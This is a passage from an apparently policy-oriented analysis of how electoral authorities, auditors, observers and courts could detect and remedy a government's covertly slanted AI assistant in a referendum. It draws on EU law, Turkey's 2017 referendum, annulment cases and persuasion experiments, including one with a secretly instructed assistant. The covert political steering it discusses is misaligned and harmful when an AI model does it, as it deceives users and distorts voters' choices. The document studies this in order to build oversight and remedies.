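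The duty to keep these records has to start well before the vote, because an order issued after polling day cannot recover a model the operator has already deleted.

### What EU law provides

The European Union has gone furthest in giving outsiders access, though mostly to bodies other than electoral authorities. The Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, the European Commission and the regulator in the country where the company is established can demand data and an explanation of how its ranking systems work. The Commission's role helps in a ratification vote because no single national government controls it.

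Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for unpublished data from very large platforms to study risks that include harm to elections. They must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The national regulator vets them and sends the request to the company, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide. A disputed request could therefore take up most of a six-week campaign before the researchers receive any data, so they should apply long before the vote.

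An electoral authority has no such right of its own under Article 40 and would have to work through the regulator. Becker Castellaro and colleagues note that electoral authorities across the EU are taking on more digital duties, but that their legal mandates and capacities vary widely.

The 45 million threshold also leaves out most of the systems that matter here. The invented country has 10 million registered voters, so its government's assistant could never reach that number at home. The strict rules therefore cover ranking bias on a global platform but not a slanted national chatbot.

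The EU's AI Act has no such threshold. Annex III lists as high-risk any AI system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", but leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising canvassers. Companies that make high-risk systems must document them, build in automatic logging and register them in an EU database, and regulators can inspect the documents. This is close to the access an electoral authority would want.

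The word "intended" makes the high-risk rules hard to apply to a general assistant. Such an assistant answers questions about tax forms and school places, and its maker will describe it that way. No government that had secretly slanted one would register it as a tool for influencing a referendum. A regulator could challenge the description, but the best evidence of the real purpose would be the instructions and logs, and the rules would help the regulator obtain these only after it had shown that the rules applied.

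The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. The transparency rules took effect in August 2026. They help people recognise AI-generated content and know when they are talking to a machine, but a chatbot that is labelled as a machine can still give a one-sided answer.

### Auditors whom companies hire

A company that will not open its records to an electoral authority may offer to hire an auditor instead. Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.

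An auditor inside the company can see things that test accounts cannot show, and the company may speak more freely to a firm it has chosen. But the company can replace an auditor whose reports it dislikes. The accord's audits concern the companies' internal controls, so an auditor could approve those controls without asking a chatbot about a referendum. The accord also does not cover an assistant that a government builds for itself.

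California has passed legal standards for independent third-party audits of AI, which the governor's office calls the first in the United States, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed them by mid-September 2026. Legal standards make it harder for a company to pass off a friendly review as an audit, but they do not by themselves require auditors to check for political neutrality.

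For a ratification vote, it would be better if the company or ministry paid for the audit but did not choose the auditor. The electoral authority could choose, but one side may have captured it. It would be safer to let the Yes and No campaigns each appoint one auditor, with the same access to the stored models and logs. Both auditors would have to protect trade secrets and voters' privacy, but they could publish separate conclusions if they disagreed. The No campaign's auditor would have a strong incentive to look for bias, and the Yes campaign's auditor to challenge weak accusations.

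## What international observers can and cannot do

A government that would never let the No campaign's auditor inspect its AI assistant may still invite foreign observers to the vote, because turning them away looks suspicious and a favorable report is useful. Turkey's government invited observers to its constitutional referendum of 16 April 2017, in which voters narrowly approved much greater powers for the president. The observers found that the two sides had not had equal opportunities. The result stood, and within a year parliament had written the most disputed decision of polling day into law.

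### How a mission works

Observers need an invitation from the host state, and usually accreditation from its electoral authority before they can enter a polling station. In the Copenhagen Document of 1990, the states that now form the OSCE promised to invite one another's observers, but only "to the extent permitted by law". Turkish law did not provide for international observers in 2017. It still did not in 2023, according to ODIHR's *General Elections 14 May and Presidential Election, Second Round 28 May 2023* (2023), so the missions in both years depended on the authorities' permission.

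Before a full mission, ODIHR sends a small team to assess what kind of observation the vote needs. A core team of experts on law, politics, the media and election administration then moves to the capital, and long-term observers follow the campaign in the regions for several weeks. Short-term observers arrive for polling day and visit polling stations.

A limited referendum mission has no short-term observers. According to ODIHR, such a mission monitors the campaign, the media, the authorities and the handling of disputes, but visits only a few polling stations. ODIHR publishes preliminary findings the day after the vote and a final report about eight weeks after the mission ends. It sent a limited mission to Turkey in 2017 and a full one in 2023.

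| | Referendum, 16 April 2017 | General elections, 14 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission opened | 30 days before the vote | 48 days before the vote |
| Experts in Ankara | 11 | 17 |
| Long-term observers | 24 | 28 |
| Observers, including parliamentarians | 63 accredited | 401 on polling day |
| Polling stations where they watched voting | A limited number | 1,022 |
| Preliminary statement | 17 April | 15 May |
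| Final report | 22 June | 29 September, after a second round |

A limited mission suits a ratification vote in one respect, because it observes the campaign, when those who stand to gain from the result can do much of their manipulation. But the fiercest dispute in Turkey was over the count, where the mission had the fewest people.

The professional standard for observers is the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), which observer organisations launched at the United Nations. Under it, missions should be impartial, take no money from the government they are observing, and seek access to every stage of the process and to election technologies. They should stay away if their presence would probably lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic vote. The number of endorsing organisations had grown from 21 to 54 by December 2025, when they met in Geneva and reaffirmed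 the principles, according to EPD's *20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting of the Declaration of Principles*. The Declaration commits the organisations that endorse it, but it cannot require a host government to give observers access.

### What Turkish voters approved

Turkish voters had a single Yes or No vote on 18 amendments affecting 72 articles of the constitution. The package abolished the post of prime minister and let the president appoint and dismiss ministers, issue decrees, declare a state of emergency, prepare the budget and dissolve parliament. It also let the president lead a political party while in office and appoint six of the 13 members of the council that oversees judges and prosecutors. The Venice Commission called the package "a dangerous step backwards" for Turkish democracy in an opinion that the European Court of Human Rights' *Cumhuriyet Halk Partisi v. Turkey*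 (2017) quotes at length.

The government needed the referendum because it lacked the votes in parliament to amend the constitution without one. Parliament could pass an amendment on its own with two-thirds of its 550 members (367), or send it to a referendum with three-fifths (330). The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) and its ally, the Nationalist Movement Party, had won 357 seats in 2015, ten short of two-thirds, and some of the ally's members did not support the amendment.

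The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which sent a delegation for polling day, asked the Venice Commission for a legal adviser. *Observation of the referendum on the constitutional amendments in Turkey* (Preda, 2017) reports that the Commission declined because it had already criticised both the text of the amendments and the procedure. This protected the Commission's reputation for impartiality, but it left the delegation without help from the body that knew the amendments best.

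### An unequal campaign

The campaign for Turkey's 2017 referendum took place under a state of emergency declared after a failed coup in July 2016. Hundreds of members of the People's Democratic Party (HDP), which supported a No vote, were in prison, including its two leaders and 83 mayors. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey Constitutional Referendum 16 April 2017* (2017) records cancelled No events, arrests of No campaigners, and speeches in which the president and prime minister likened No supporters to terrorists. The electoral authority, the Supreme Board of Elections, ruled that only eligible political parties could hold campaign meetings, which excluded civil society groups. Three of its members dissented.

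Yes campaigners faced attacks too. The interior ministry counted 67 incidents aimed at political parties, 45 of them at the AKP. The ministry was part of a government campaigning for Yes, so its count deserves some caution.

The observers' most useful evidence came from monitoring five television channels and three newspapers. The Yes campaign received 76 per cent of the television airtime, mostly positive in tone, while the No campaign received 23.5 per cent of airtime and space, mostly neutral. The president accounted for 29 per cent of television airtime, although the constitution then required him to be non-partisan. When somebody complained about his campaigning, the board replied that it had no authority over him.

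On 9 February, nine weeks before the vote, an emergency decree also repealed the board's power to punish biased broadcasters. Turkey's constitution delays changes to election law for a year, much as the Revised Code recommends, but the board applied the repeal at once. The broadcasting regulator kept monitoring and by 29 March had reported 70 violations, of which 62 favoured Yes. The board answered that it had no legal basis to act on them, so the monitoring did little to help the No side.

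### The unstamped ballots

In Turkey, the committee running a polling station stamps the back of each ballot paper to prevent anyone from slipping in papers from outside. Under the law and a circular that the electoral board had issued in February, unstamped ballots were invalid.

According to the main opposition, the Republican People's Party (CHP), voting in the eastern provinces ended at 4 p.m. About ten minutes later, the AKP's representative told the board that some polling stations had used unstamped ballots and envelopes, and asked it to accept them. At about 4.45 p.m., 15 minutes before polls closed in the west, the board declared them valid nationwide.

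The board sent the new rule to local officials by text message. One district board received it 25 minutes after counting began, and the provincial board in Samsun said it received nothing. The board that counted votes from abroad refused to apply the rule. An unstamped ballot could therefore be valid in one place and invalid in another.

The board argued that voters should not lose their votes because officials had forgotten to stamp the ballots. This is a reasonable concern, and some electoral courts would share it. But the CHP proposed counting the unstamped ballots separately and deciding on their validity afterwards, which was a better procedure. Instead, the CHP said, committees began stamping these ballots after voting had ended, so nobody could tell them from the others. The board could not tell ODIHR how many unstamped ballots there had been.

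That missing number matters because the result was close. Yes won by 25,157,463 votes to 23,779,141, a lead of 1,378,322. The CHP alleged that more than a million ballots might be affected. If exactly a million were affected, all for Yes, discarding them would still have left Yes about 378,000 ahead. A dissenting board member referred to a public perception that the figure could be 2.5 million. Discarding that many would have reversed the result only if at least about 78 per cent of them were for Yes.

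If honest officials had forgotten to stamp the ballots, the unstamped ones should have split roughly like all the others, unless the mistakes were concentrated in one side's strongholds. Discarding 2.5 million of them would then have cut the Yes lead by only about 70,000. A large Yes majority among the unstamped ballots would have been a warning sign of fraud, while an even split would have supported the board's explanation. The board validated the ballots before anyone had counted them separately, and so lost evidence that might have cleared it.

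The observers could not supply the number either. There were about 175,000 polling station committees, so even if each of the 63 accredited observers had worked alone and visited ten stations, they would have seen fewer than 0.4 per cent of them.

### Appeals without a court

On 18 April, the CHP asked the board to annul the result, and the board refused the next day. Two other parties and thousands of citizens also appealed. The board rejected every appeal, with one member dissenting. Under the constitution, no other authority could hear an appeal against the board's decisions, so the board itself had the final say on whether it should have accepted the ballots.

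The CHP then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the case inadmissible in November 2017. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees free elections in "the choice of the legislature". The Court held, by a majority, that a referendum is not such an election, because it is not held at regular intervals and does not choose anyone for a post. The CHP argued that this referendum changed the political system so deeply that the guarantee ought to apply. The Court answered that the wording could not be read that broadly, and cited its decision a few months earlier on Scotland's independence referendum.

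The Court's reading of the text is hard to fault, but it has the awkward result that voters can invoke this right when they elect a parliament but not when they decide whether a president may dissolve it. The No side in another member state's ratification vote could not invoke it either.

The Court referred readers to ODIHR's report for details of the alleged irregularities. A thorough report can preserve evidence for a court that is willing to hear the case, but in this instance no court was.

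### What followed from the report

Erdoğan responded to the observers in a speech the day after the vote, telling them, "Know your place first," according to the German broadcaster DW. Preda, who led the parliamentary delegation, deplored the fact that the president and foreign minister had publicly questioned its credibility.

ODIHR's final report made 23 recommendations. One of the seven priority recommendations was not to change counting procedures on the day of a referendum. In March 2018 the Turkish parliament changed the law so that ballots without the committee's stamp could be valid. The Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on Amendments to the Electoral Legislation and Related "Harmonisation Laws"* (2018) criticised this as weakening a safeguard. The same law replaced party nominees with civil servants as heads of polling station committees. Parliament passed the law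 14 weeks before the next national elections, and it could apply to them because the 2017 amendments had suspended the one-year delay for those elections.

Turkey followed some of the observers' recommendations. In 2022, it lowered the share of the vote that a party needs to enter parliament, as ODIHR and the Venice Commission had long advised. But when ODIHR returned in 2023, it again had to recommend a law on observers and court review of the election board's decisions, which would have limited the board's control over disputed results.

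The mission was still useful because it established, within a day of the vote, who had dominated broadcast coverage and which rules had changed. If ODIHR had stayed away to avoid lending the referendum legitimacy, the government's account would have been less contested. The preliminary statement was too critical for anyone to plausibly call it an endorsement.

### What a larger mission can establish

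With more observers, a mission can report more about the count. In 2023, observers rated the voting positively in 96 per cent of the 1,022 polling stations where they watched it, and the counting positively in 104 of 120. ODIHR also compared about 100 randomly chosen polling station records from the first round with the official results. Some records contained lawful corrections, but all the figures matched.

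That is good evidence against widespread tampering between the polling station and the final total, but weaker evidence against small-scale tampering. If somebody had altered 3 per cent of the records, a random sample of 100 would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. The sample also came from records that observers had collected, so it could not reveal changes confined to places they never visited.

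Domestic observers can cover far more polling stations than foreign ones, so a government that admits 400 foreigners but keeps out thousands of its own citizens has given up very little. Turkey's electoral board refused to accredit two human rights organisations in 2017, and the authorities had dissolved 1,583 civil society groups since the coup attempt, at least three of which had supported earlier observation efforts. In 2023 the board again refused to accredit civil society groups, but many of their members observed as party representatives or ordinary citizens. Some groups ran a parallel tabulation, in which volunteers collect results from polling stations and add them up independently.

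### Observing an AI system

ODIHR could measure television bias by recording the broadcasts, but a chatbot or a personalised feed has no single version to record. Observers can read public posts, as the 2023 mission did, but posts are a poor guide to who has an advantage. ODIHR found that most candidates and parties broke the campaign silence on social networks around polling day, while Erdoğan and the AKP were among the few that did not. Yet the ruling side had the larger advantage, because the public broadcasters had clearly favoured it.

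Observers could test an assistant by asking it questions, and their long-term teams are well suited to this. If 24 observers each asked 20 questions a day for four weeks, they would collect 13,440 answers from different regions. That is enough to detect a fairly modest lean toward one side, provided the questions are varied and the mission asks a neutral assistant the same ones. Reviewing every answer would take 448 hours at two minutes each, so a small mission might have to review a sample. The observers would also need accounts that look like local voters', since an assistant could treat a foreign visitor differently.

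Observers would have to start an audit early, because the press pays most attention to their preliminary statement, which comes out the day after the vote. In Turkey's constitutional referendum, the electoral board declared the final result eight weeks before ODIHR published its full report. An audit that appeared only in that report would have come out after the constitution had changed.

No observer organisation appears to have a right to inspect a private company's model or a feed's ranking system. The 2005 Declaration's reference to election technologies might help observers inspect voting machines or software for adding up results, but a ministry could argue that its general-purpose assistant is not an election technology, even if millions of people ask it about the referendum.

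The best time to ask for more access is before the mission agrees to come. During the needs assessment, ODIHR could ask the government to keep every version of its assistant and let specialists test them, and ODIHR could then publish the reply. If the government refused or withdrew the invitation, voters would at least learn before polling day that it did not want anyone to examine the assistant. But observers who insist on access to the assistant may lose access to everything else, and a mission that can document arrests and airtime is probably worth more than staying away on principle.

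Observer organisations have put the subject on their agenda. ECES, a European centre that supports elections, says the Geneva meeting in December 2025 included sessions on disinformation and artificial intelligence. The Carter Center (2025), which helped draft the Declaration, listed digital technologies among the urgent problems facing elections. Neither statement gives observers new powers over the companies or ministries that run AI systems.

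### Who invites the observers and who supports them

A beneficiary that controls the invitations can influence who assesses the vote by inviting a serious mission late, refusing particular members, or adding delegations that it expects to be kinder. In 2017, Turkey's election board gave guest status to two officials from Madagascar and an eight-member delegation from a joint assembly of Turkic-speaking countries. OSCE/ODIHR does not report their conclusions, and there is no reason to assume that they whitewashed the vote. But a government can quote a friendly delegation as readily as a critical one, and many voters will not know the difference. Voters could check how long each mission stayed, whether it published its method, and who paid for it.

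In 2023 the board rejected several observers from ODIHR and the OSCE's parliamentary assembly without a clear explanation. Officials and other people also kept observers out of at least 36 polling stations in the first round. These refusals did not stop the mission, but a host that can exclude individuals has some influence over who writes the report.

Observer missions also depend on having enough governments willing to support them. The OSCE adopts its budget by consensus, so a state that ODIHR has criticised can help to hold up the money for ODIHR's next mission. The 36 experts and long-term observers in Turkey in 2017, including the head of mission, came from 20 countries, which made it harder for one government to control the findings.

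The United States, a large supporter of international observation, is pulling back from related bodies. On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum to that effect (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). It covers 66 organisations and instruments, according to *US presidency* (Farand, 2026). Lawfare lists the Venice Commission and International IDEA among them.

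The announcement did not immediately end American membership of the Venice Commission. The Commission's president, Marta Cartabia, spoke of a decision to "initiate the procedure", according to Agence Europe's *Marta Cartabia regrets withdrawal of United States*. Il Sole 24 Ore gives the end of 2026 as the departure date. It is less clear when the United States will leave International IDEA.

The US withdrawal from both bodies should have little direct effect on referendum observation, because ODIHR runs its missions separately from them. It does more damage to the standards that observers apply, because a government facing a critical report can now point out that the United States chose to leave the body that wrote the referendum code.

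## When a manipulated vote can be annulled

Observers can document an unfair campaign, but only a court or another appeal body can cancel the result, and a breach of the rules alone is rarely enough. Under the Venice Commission's election and referendum codes, the appeal body should be able to annul a vote where irregularities "may have affected the outcome". If the winning side cheated but would have won anyway, the result stands. In Turkey, the No side never reached a court that could apply this test.

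### What a court has to find

Countries read the test differently, according to the Venice Commission's January 2025 *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts*. Norway and Romania appear to require that the irregularities more likely than not changed the result. In Estonia, Mexico, Serbia and South Korea, a possible effect is enough. Austria's Constitutional Court treats the test as met once somebody has broken a rule meant to prevent manipulation, even without evidence of manipulation. On that basis it annulled the presidential runoff of May 2016, after officials had mishandled postal votes and given selected journalists early results.

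The Commission wants a high threshold for annulling a vote. The irregularities should raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but the Commission thinks requiring proof that they changed it would be too strict.

When ballots are miscounted, a court can often use arithmetic to determine whether the errors could have changed the result. If 500 people voted twice in a district, their double votes could have decided a race won by 300 votes, but not one won by 5,000. Where the number of bad ballots is unknown, experts can compare the affected polling stations with similar ones nearby.

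No such number exists for persuasion, because the ballot is secret and a voter who consulted an AI assistant may not know whether it changed their mind. The voter probably also watched television and argued with relatives, which makes the assistant's effect hard to isolate. If everyone in the country can use the assistant, there are no unaffected polling stations for comparison. The Commission still accepts that gross breaches of campaign rules can justify annulment, since the rules would otherwise lose their effect, but it wants judges to explain their method and reasoning openly.

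### Ireland upheld a vote and Switzerland annulled one

In November 1995, Irish voters approved divorce by about 9,000 votes out of more than a million, so about 4,500 voters switching sides would have reversed the result. Earlier that month, the Supreme Court had ruled in the McKenna case that the government could not spend public money on the Yes side alone. Des Hanafin, an opponent of divorce, then petitioned the High Court to set the result aside. The Irish Times' *Success for divorce poll appeal looks unlikely* gives this chronology.

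The courts placed the burden of proof on Hanafin. The High Court found that he had not shown, even on the balance of probability, that the unlawful spending materially affected the result, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1996. According to The Irish Times' *People voted with full knowledge of what the Government had done*, Mr Justice Barrington doubted that evidence about opinion during the campaign could establish what happened on polling day. Support for Yes had been sliding in the polls. The Irish Times' *State's support for Yes vote always controversial* describes evidence from a pollster who credited the government's hard-hitting final week of campaigning, not its advertising.

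Mr Justice O'Flaherty found no evidence that the advertising "either did or did not affect the result" (The Irish Times, *Hanafin faced uphill task to prove cause of poll defeat*). Hanafin lost because he had the burden of proof. If the government had needed to prove its advertising harmless, the same lack of evidence would have led to the result being annulled.

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court reached the opposite result on 10 April 2019. In 2016, 50.8 per cent of voters had rejected an initiative on the taxation of married couples, a margin of 55,000 votes. Before the vote, the government had said that the existing system penalised 80,000 two-income couples. It later admitted that the figure was around 450,000, and the party behind the initiative, the CVP, filed a complaint (figures from SwissCommunity's *A clear judgement with unclear consequences*). The court annulled the vote, the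 first time a nationwide ballot had been annulled in Switzerland. According to Swissinfo, it reasoned that the outcome might have been different because the result was close and the irregularity severe.

The CVP had to bring the case and point to the error, which the government had already conceded. The court then inferred from the size of the error and the closeness of the vote that the error might have affected the result. In practice, the party did not have to show that the error had probably changed the result, which was the burden that defeated Hanafin.

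The margins do not explain the difference, since the Irish gap was less than a percentage point and the Swiss one was 1.6 points. The breaches also differed in what voters knew. Irish voters knew before polling day that the advertising was unlawful, because the Supreme Court had stopped it, and they could discount it if they wished. Swiss voters had no reason to discount an official figure that looked sound until 2018. A secret instruction to a chatbot is more like the Swiss error, because voters cannot allow for a slant they do not know about.

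In Ireland, a challenger still needs the High Court's leave before presenting a referendum petition. The requirement applied to the applicant in *Byrne v Ireland* (2018), which concerned the referendum of 25 May 2018.

### Romania's cancelled election

Neither referendum involved AI, but Romania's 2024 presidential election did, according to the court that annulled it. After the first round on 24 November, two candidates asked the Constitutional Court to cancel the result, alleging illegal campaign finance and deception of voters. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the authorities released declassified intelligence reports. On 6 December, two days before the runoff was due, the court annulled the election and ordered a new one.

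The court said the reports had revealed voter manipulation and unequal opportunities through the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI, and campaign money from undeclared sources. These grounds concern how people ran and funded the campaign. They do not include an estimate of how many votes it changed, although Romania is one of the countries that appear to require a probable effect for annulment.

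The procedure was also unusual. The court acted on its own initiative, under a broad constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections. It did not mention the article of Romanian election law specifically on annulment, which requires the competitors to apply. The Venice Commission, which the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had asked for advice, declined to judge the facts or the ruling and wrote general standards instead. The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH argued in *Venice Commission* that the annulment breached the Commission's standards on procedural rights and that the court should review its own decision, though the group did not expect it to do so.

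Romania repeated the election in May 2025, and Nicușor Dan won. The authorities had barred Călin Georgescu, who led the annulled first round, from standing. Because voters had a different list of candidates, the second result can't be used to judge how AI affected the first.

### The Venice Commission's conditions

The Urgent Report sets out when a court may cancel an election. Its main conditions are these:

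1. Annulment is a last resort, and the irregularities must be serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome.
2. The highest electoral body should take the decision, and a top court should be able to review it.
3. If a court can act without a complaint at all, the law should limit this power to exceptional circumstances.
4. Everyone who stands to lose from the annulment must be able to submit evidence and arguments.
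5. The decision must identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and it must not rest solely on classified intelligence.
6. Voters should be able to challenge a result over the conduct of private companies, social media and foreign states, as well as their own government.
7. Deadlines should be reasonable, and may be longer when the dispute concerns campaigning or campaign finance.

The report is about elections, but a court could borrow most of these conditions for a ratification vote.

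The sixth condition matters most for AI, because in a number of countries the conduct of outsiders such as the media cannot lead to annulment. But the Commission doubts that the content of candidates' campaign messages could justify cancelling an election, given their freedom of expression. A challenge to a slanted AI assistant should therefore focus on who controlled and paid for it. Such a challenge is easier when the assistant belongs to the government, which has a duty of neutrality and cannot claim a candidate's freedom to exaggerate.

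Some national rules cover only some kinds of AI manipulation. Norway's parliament can order a new election, by a two-thirds majority, if an extraordinary event has prevented a significant share of the electorate from voting. According to the Commission, such events include disinformation campaigns. A fake announcement that the vote was cancelled might qualify, but an AI assistant that gave voters a one-sided account of the proposal would not, because they could still vote.

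The Commission also notes that a constitutional court may be able to annul a vote because the law failed to regulate important aspects of the campaign. This could help the No side if the government had deliberately left AI assistants out of its referendum law. It could also help the government if it lost the vote and the court let it rely on its own omission.

### How far AI moves voters

Courts can draw on several large experiments to judge whether an AI assistant may have changed a result. In one, published by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They put the usual effect of political advertising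 on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people (a figure from e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*). PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. Few people have a lifelong loyalty to one side of that question. A ratification vote is formally a ballot measure too, but many voters will treat it as a verdict on the leader, so the smaller effect from the presidential race may be the better guide.

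*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of its kind, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. It found that a conversation with one version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and one with Grok-3 by 9.1. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

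Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, whom they paid to prepare and offered cash bonuses. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of those who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length and compared it with debaters they had coached. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent evidence that a chatbot persuades better than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

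Most of these figures are in points on an opinion scale, but a court needs to know how many votes changed. Someone whose support for the proposal rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 has changed their opinion but will still vote No.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a machine that was openly trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something much closer to what a government might do. The researchers built their own assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

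One group's assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, but at the end, people in one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The researchers converted the answers into votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

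Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economics. When it did come up, the assistant devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

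A referendum assistant might instead slant its answers when voters ask what the proposal means. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to this case. They paid 2,922 participants to discuss social media with an assistant that gave either a favourable account or a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about five times the covert effect and a little under half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, 0.101 standard deviations remained.

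### Why real effects may be smaller or larger

Laboratory experiments overstate real effects when they test conversations that people would never have in daily life. According to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections and voting accounted for about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. People who raise politics with a chatbot also tend to be politically engaged, and their minds are harder to change. Voters hear the other side as well, and if they talk to the chatbot weeks before they vote, much of the effect has worn off by polling day.

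Other differences suggest that the effect could be larger in a real referendum. A voter may have used an assistant for years, rather than the weeks of the study, and trust it more as a result. Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions, while a government could train the model to persuade or feed it biased sources. They also deliberately restrained their assistant, and its users knew they were in a study. Finally, a referendum puts the same unfamiliar question to millions of people at once, so far more of them may ask an assistant about it than would bring up basic income unprompted.

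*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, and found sizeable effects on behaviour. An assistant could therefore affect who turns out without changing anyone's opinions.

### The invented vote

In the invented country, the assistant decided the result only if it switched more than 90,000 of its 2.4 million users (3.75%). Taken at face value, the covert effect of 1 point equals 24,000 switches. The top of the interval, 3.7 points, equals 88,800, just short of what the government needed.

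Even these estimates are too high, because the experimental assistant argued against each user's own view, so almost all users could switch to its side. An assistant that always favours Yes gains no votes from users who already favour Yes. If the users would otherwise have split evenly, only 1.2 million could have switched to Yes, and the estimates fall to 12,000 and 44,400.

The table shows how many people the assistant would have had to reach under different assumptions. The 10-point figure for slanted answers is a rough conversion of the social media result, which assumes that the effect turns into votes at the same rate as in the open conversation. In that test the assistant pushed everyone in the same direction, so all 2.4 million users count. The last row assumes that 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, in line with the 2025 British study.

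| What the assistant did | Shift in votes (points) | Users it had to reach | Users available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the vote unprompted for eight weeks, best estimate | 1 | 9 million | 1.2 million |
| The same, top of the interval | 3.7 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Slanted its answers when users asked about the vote | about 10 | 900,000 | 2.4 million |
| Argued openly for Yes just before polling day | 21 | 430,000 | 1.2 million |
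| Argued openly for Yes a month earlier | about 8 | 1.07 million | 1.2 million |

Covert mentions would almost certainly not have been enough. Slanted answers could have been, if more than a third of users asked about the referendum. That share seems high but not absurd for a vote this important. These figures come from American and British volunteers arguing about other subjects, so they are a guide to what is plausible but cannot prove what happened in a particular vote.

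Whether a manipulated vote can be annulled depends as much on the margin as on the method of manipulation. If Yes had won by 9,000 votes, as it did in Ireland, the government would have needed to switch only 4,500 votes, and even the best estimate of the number switched by covert persuasion is more than twice that.

A court could learn more from the assistant's logs, without needing to know how anybody voted. If fewer than 90,000 users saw anything about the referendum, the assistant cannot have switched enough votes to change the result, however persuasive it was. If a million did, the No side has a serious case.

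Without the logs, the outcome depends on where the case is heard. Irish judges would probably dismiss it, because nobody could prove that the slant changed the result. Swiss judges might regard a secret instruction as severe enough to annul the vote, though the three-point margin is nearly twice the margin in the case they decided in 2019.

### When the beneficiary lost

Suppose instead that No had won by 180,000 votes. The government's intelligence service announces that foreign chatbots favoured No, and a friendly court annuls the result without waiting for a complaint. The government stays in office until the new vote, because previous office holders stay on after an annulment unless the constitution clearly provides for someone else. Romania's court likewise ruled that the incumbent president should remain until a successor took office. Every large campaign now contains some AI-generated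 material favouring each side, so a government that wants an annulment can always find some to cite as evidence.

Several of the Venice Commission's conditions would obstruct this plan. The No campaign would have a right to answer the evidence, the court could not rely on secret intelligence alone, and it would have to explain why the chatbots may have changed the result. The experiments would help the No side, because a government that lost by three points would have to explain how foreign chatbots had an effect that Velez and colleagues could not produce in eight weeks with their own assistant.

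A country could also remove the government's incentive to have a No vote annulled. Its law could end the government's term on the original date whatever happens to the vote, so that annulment would not give it more time in office. The law could also bar the government from using the behaviour of an AI system it controls, or a gap in rules it wrote, as grounds for annulment.

There is a good argument for requiring stronger evidence to annul a No than to annul a Yes. A government that wrongly loses a referendum keeps the powers it already had and can ask again later, but one that wrongly wins gains new powers, which it may use to prevent anyone from reversing the decision. It should still be possible to annul a No, since somebody might manipulate voters into one.

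### Who should have to prove it

The most promising change is to shift the burden of proof to a party that withholds its data. This has legal precedent. As The Irish Times noted of the Hanafin case, courts sometimes presume a fact in favour of a side that has particular difficulty proving it.

In the invented country, the No side would first have to produce evidence of a slant, such as an audit or a leaked instruction. The court would then order the government to hand over its logs and stored models. If it complied, the No side would have to use them to make its case in the ordinary way. If it refused or had deleted them, the court would presume that the slant may have changed the result, and the government would have to prove otherwise. A government whose logs showed 80,000 conversations about the vote would have a strong reason to disclose them.

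The presumption must work only against the side that withholds records. Otherwise a government that lost could destroy its own logs and demand a new vote because nobody could rule out manipulation. The presumption also works badly against a private company that is not a party to the case, because a company that could get a referendum annulled by withholding records would hold a veto over the result. Daily fines would be a better way to get those records. But if the company acted together with the beneficiary, a court could reasonably count the company's refusal against both.

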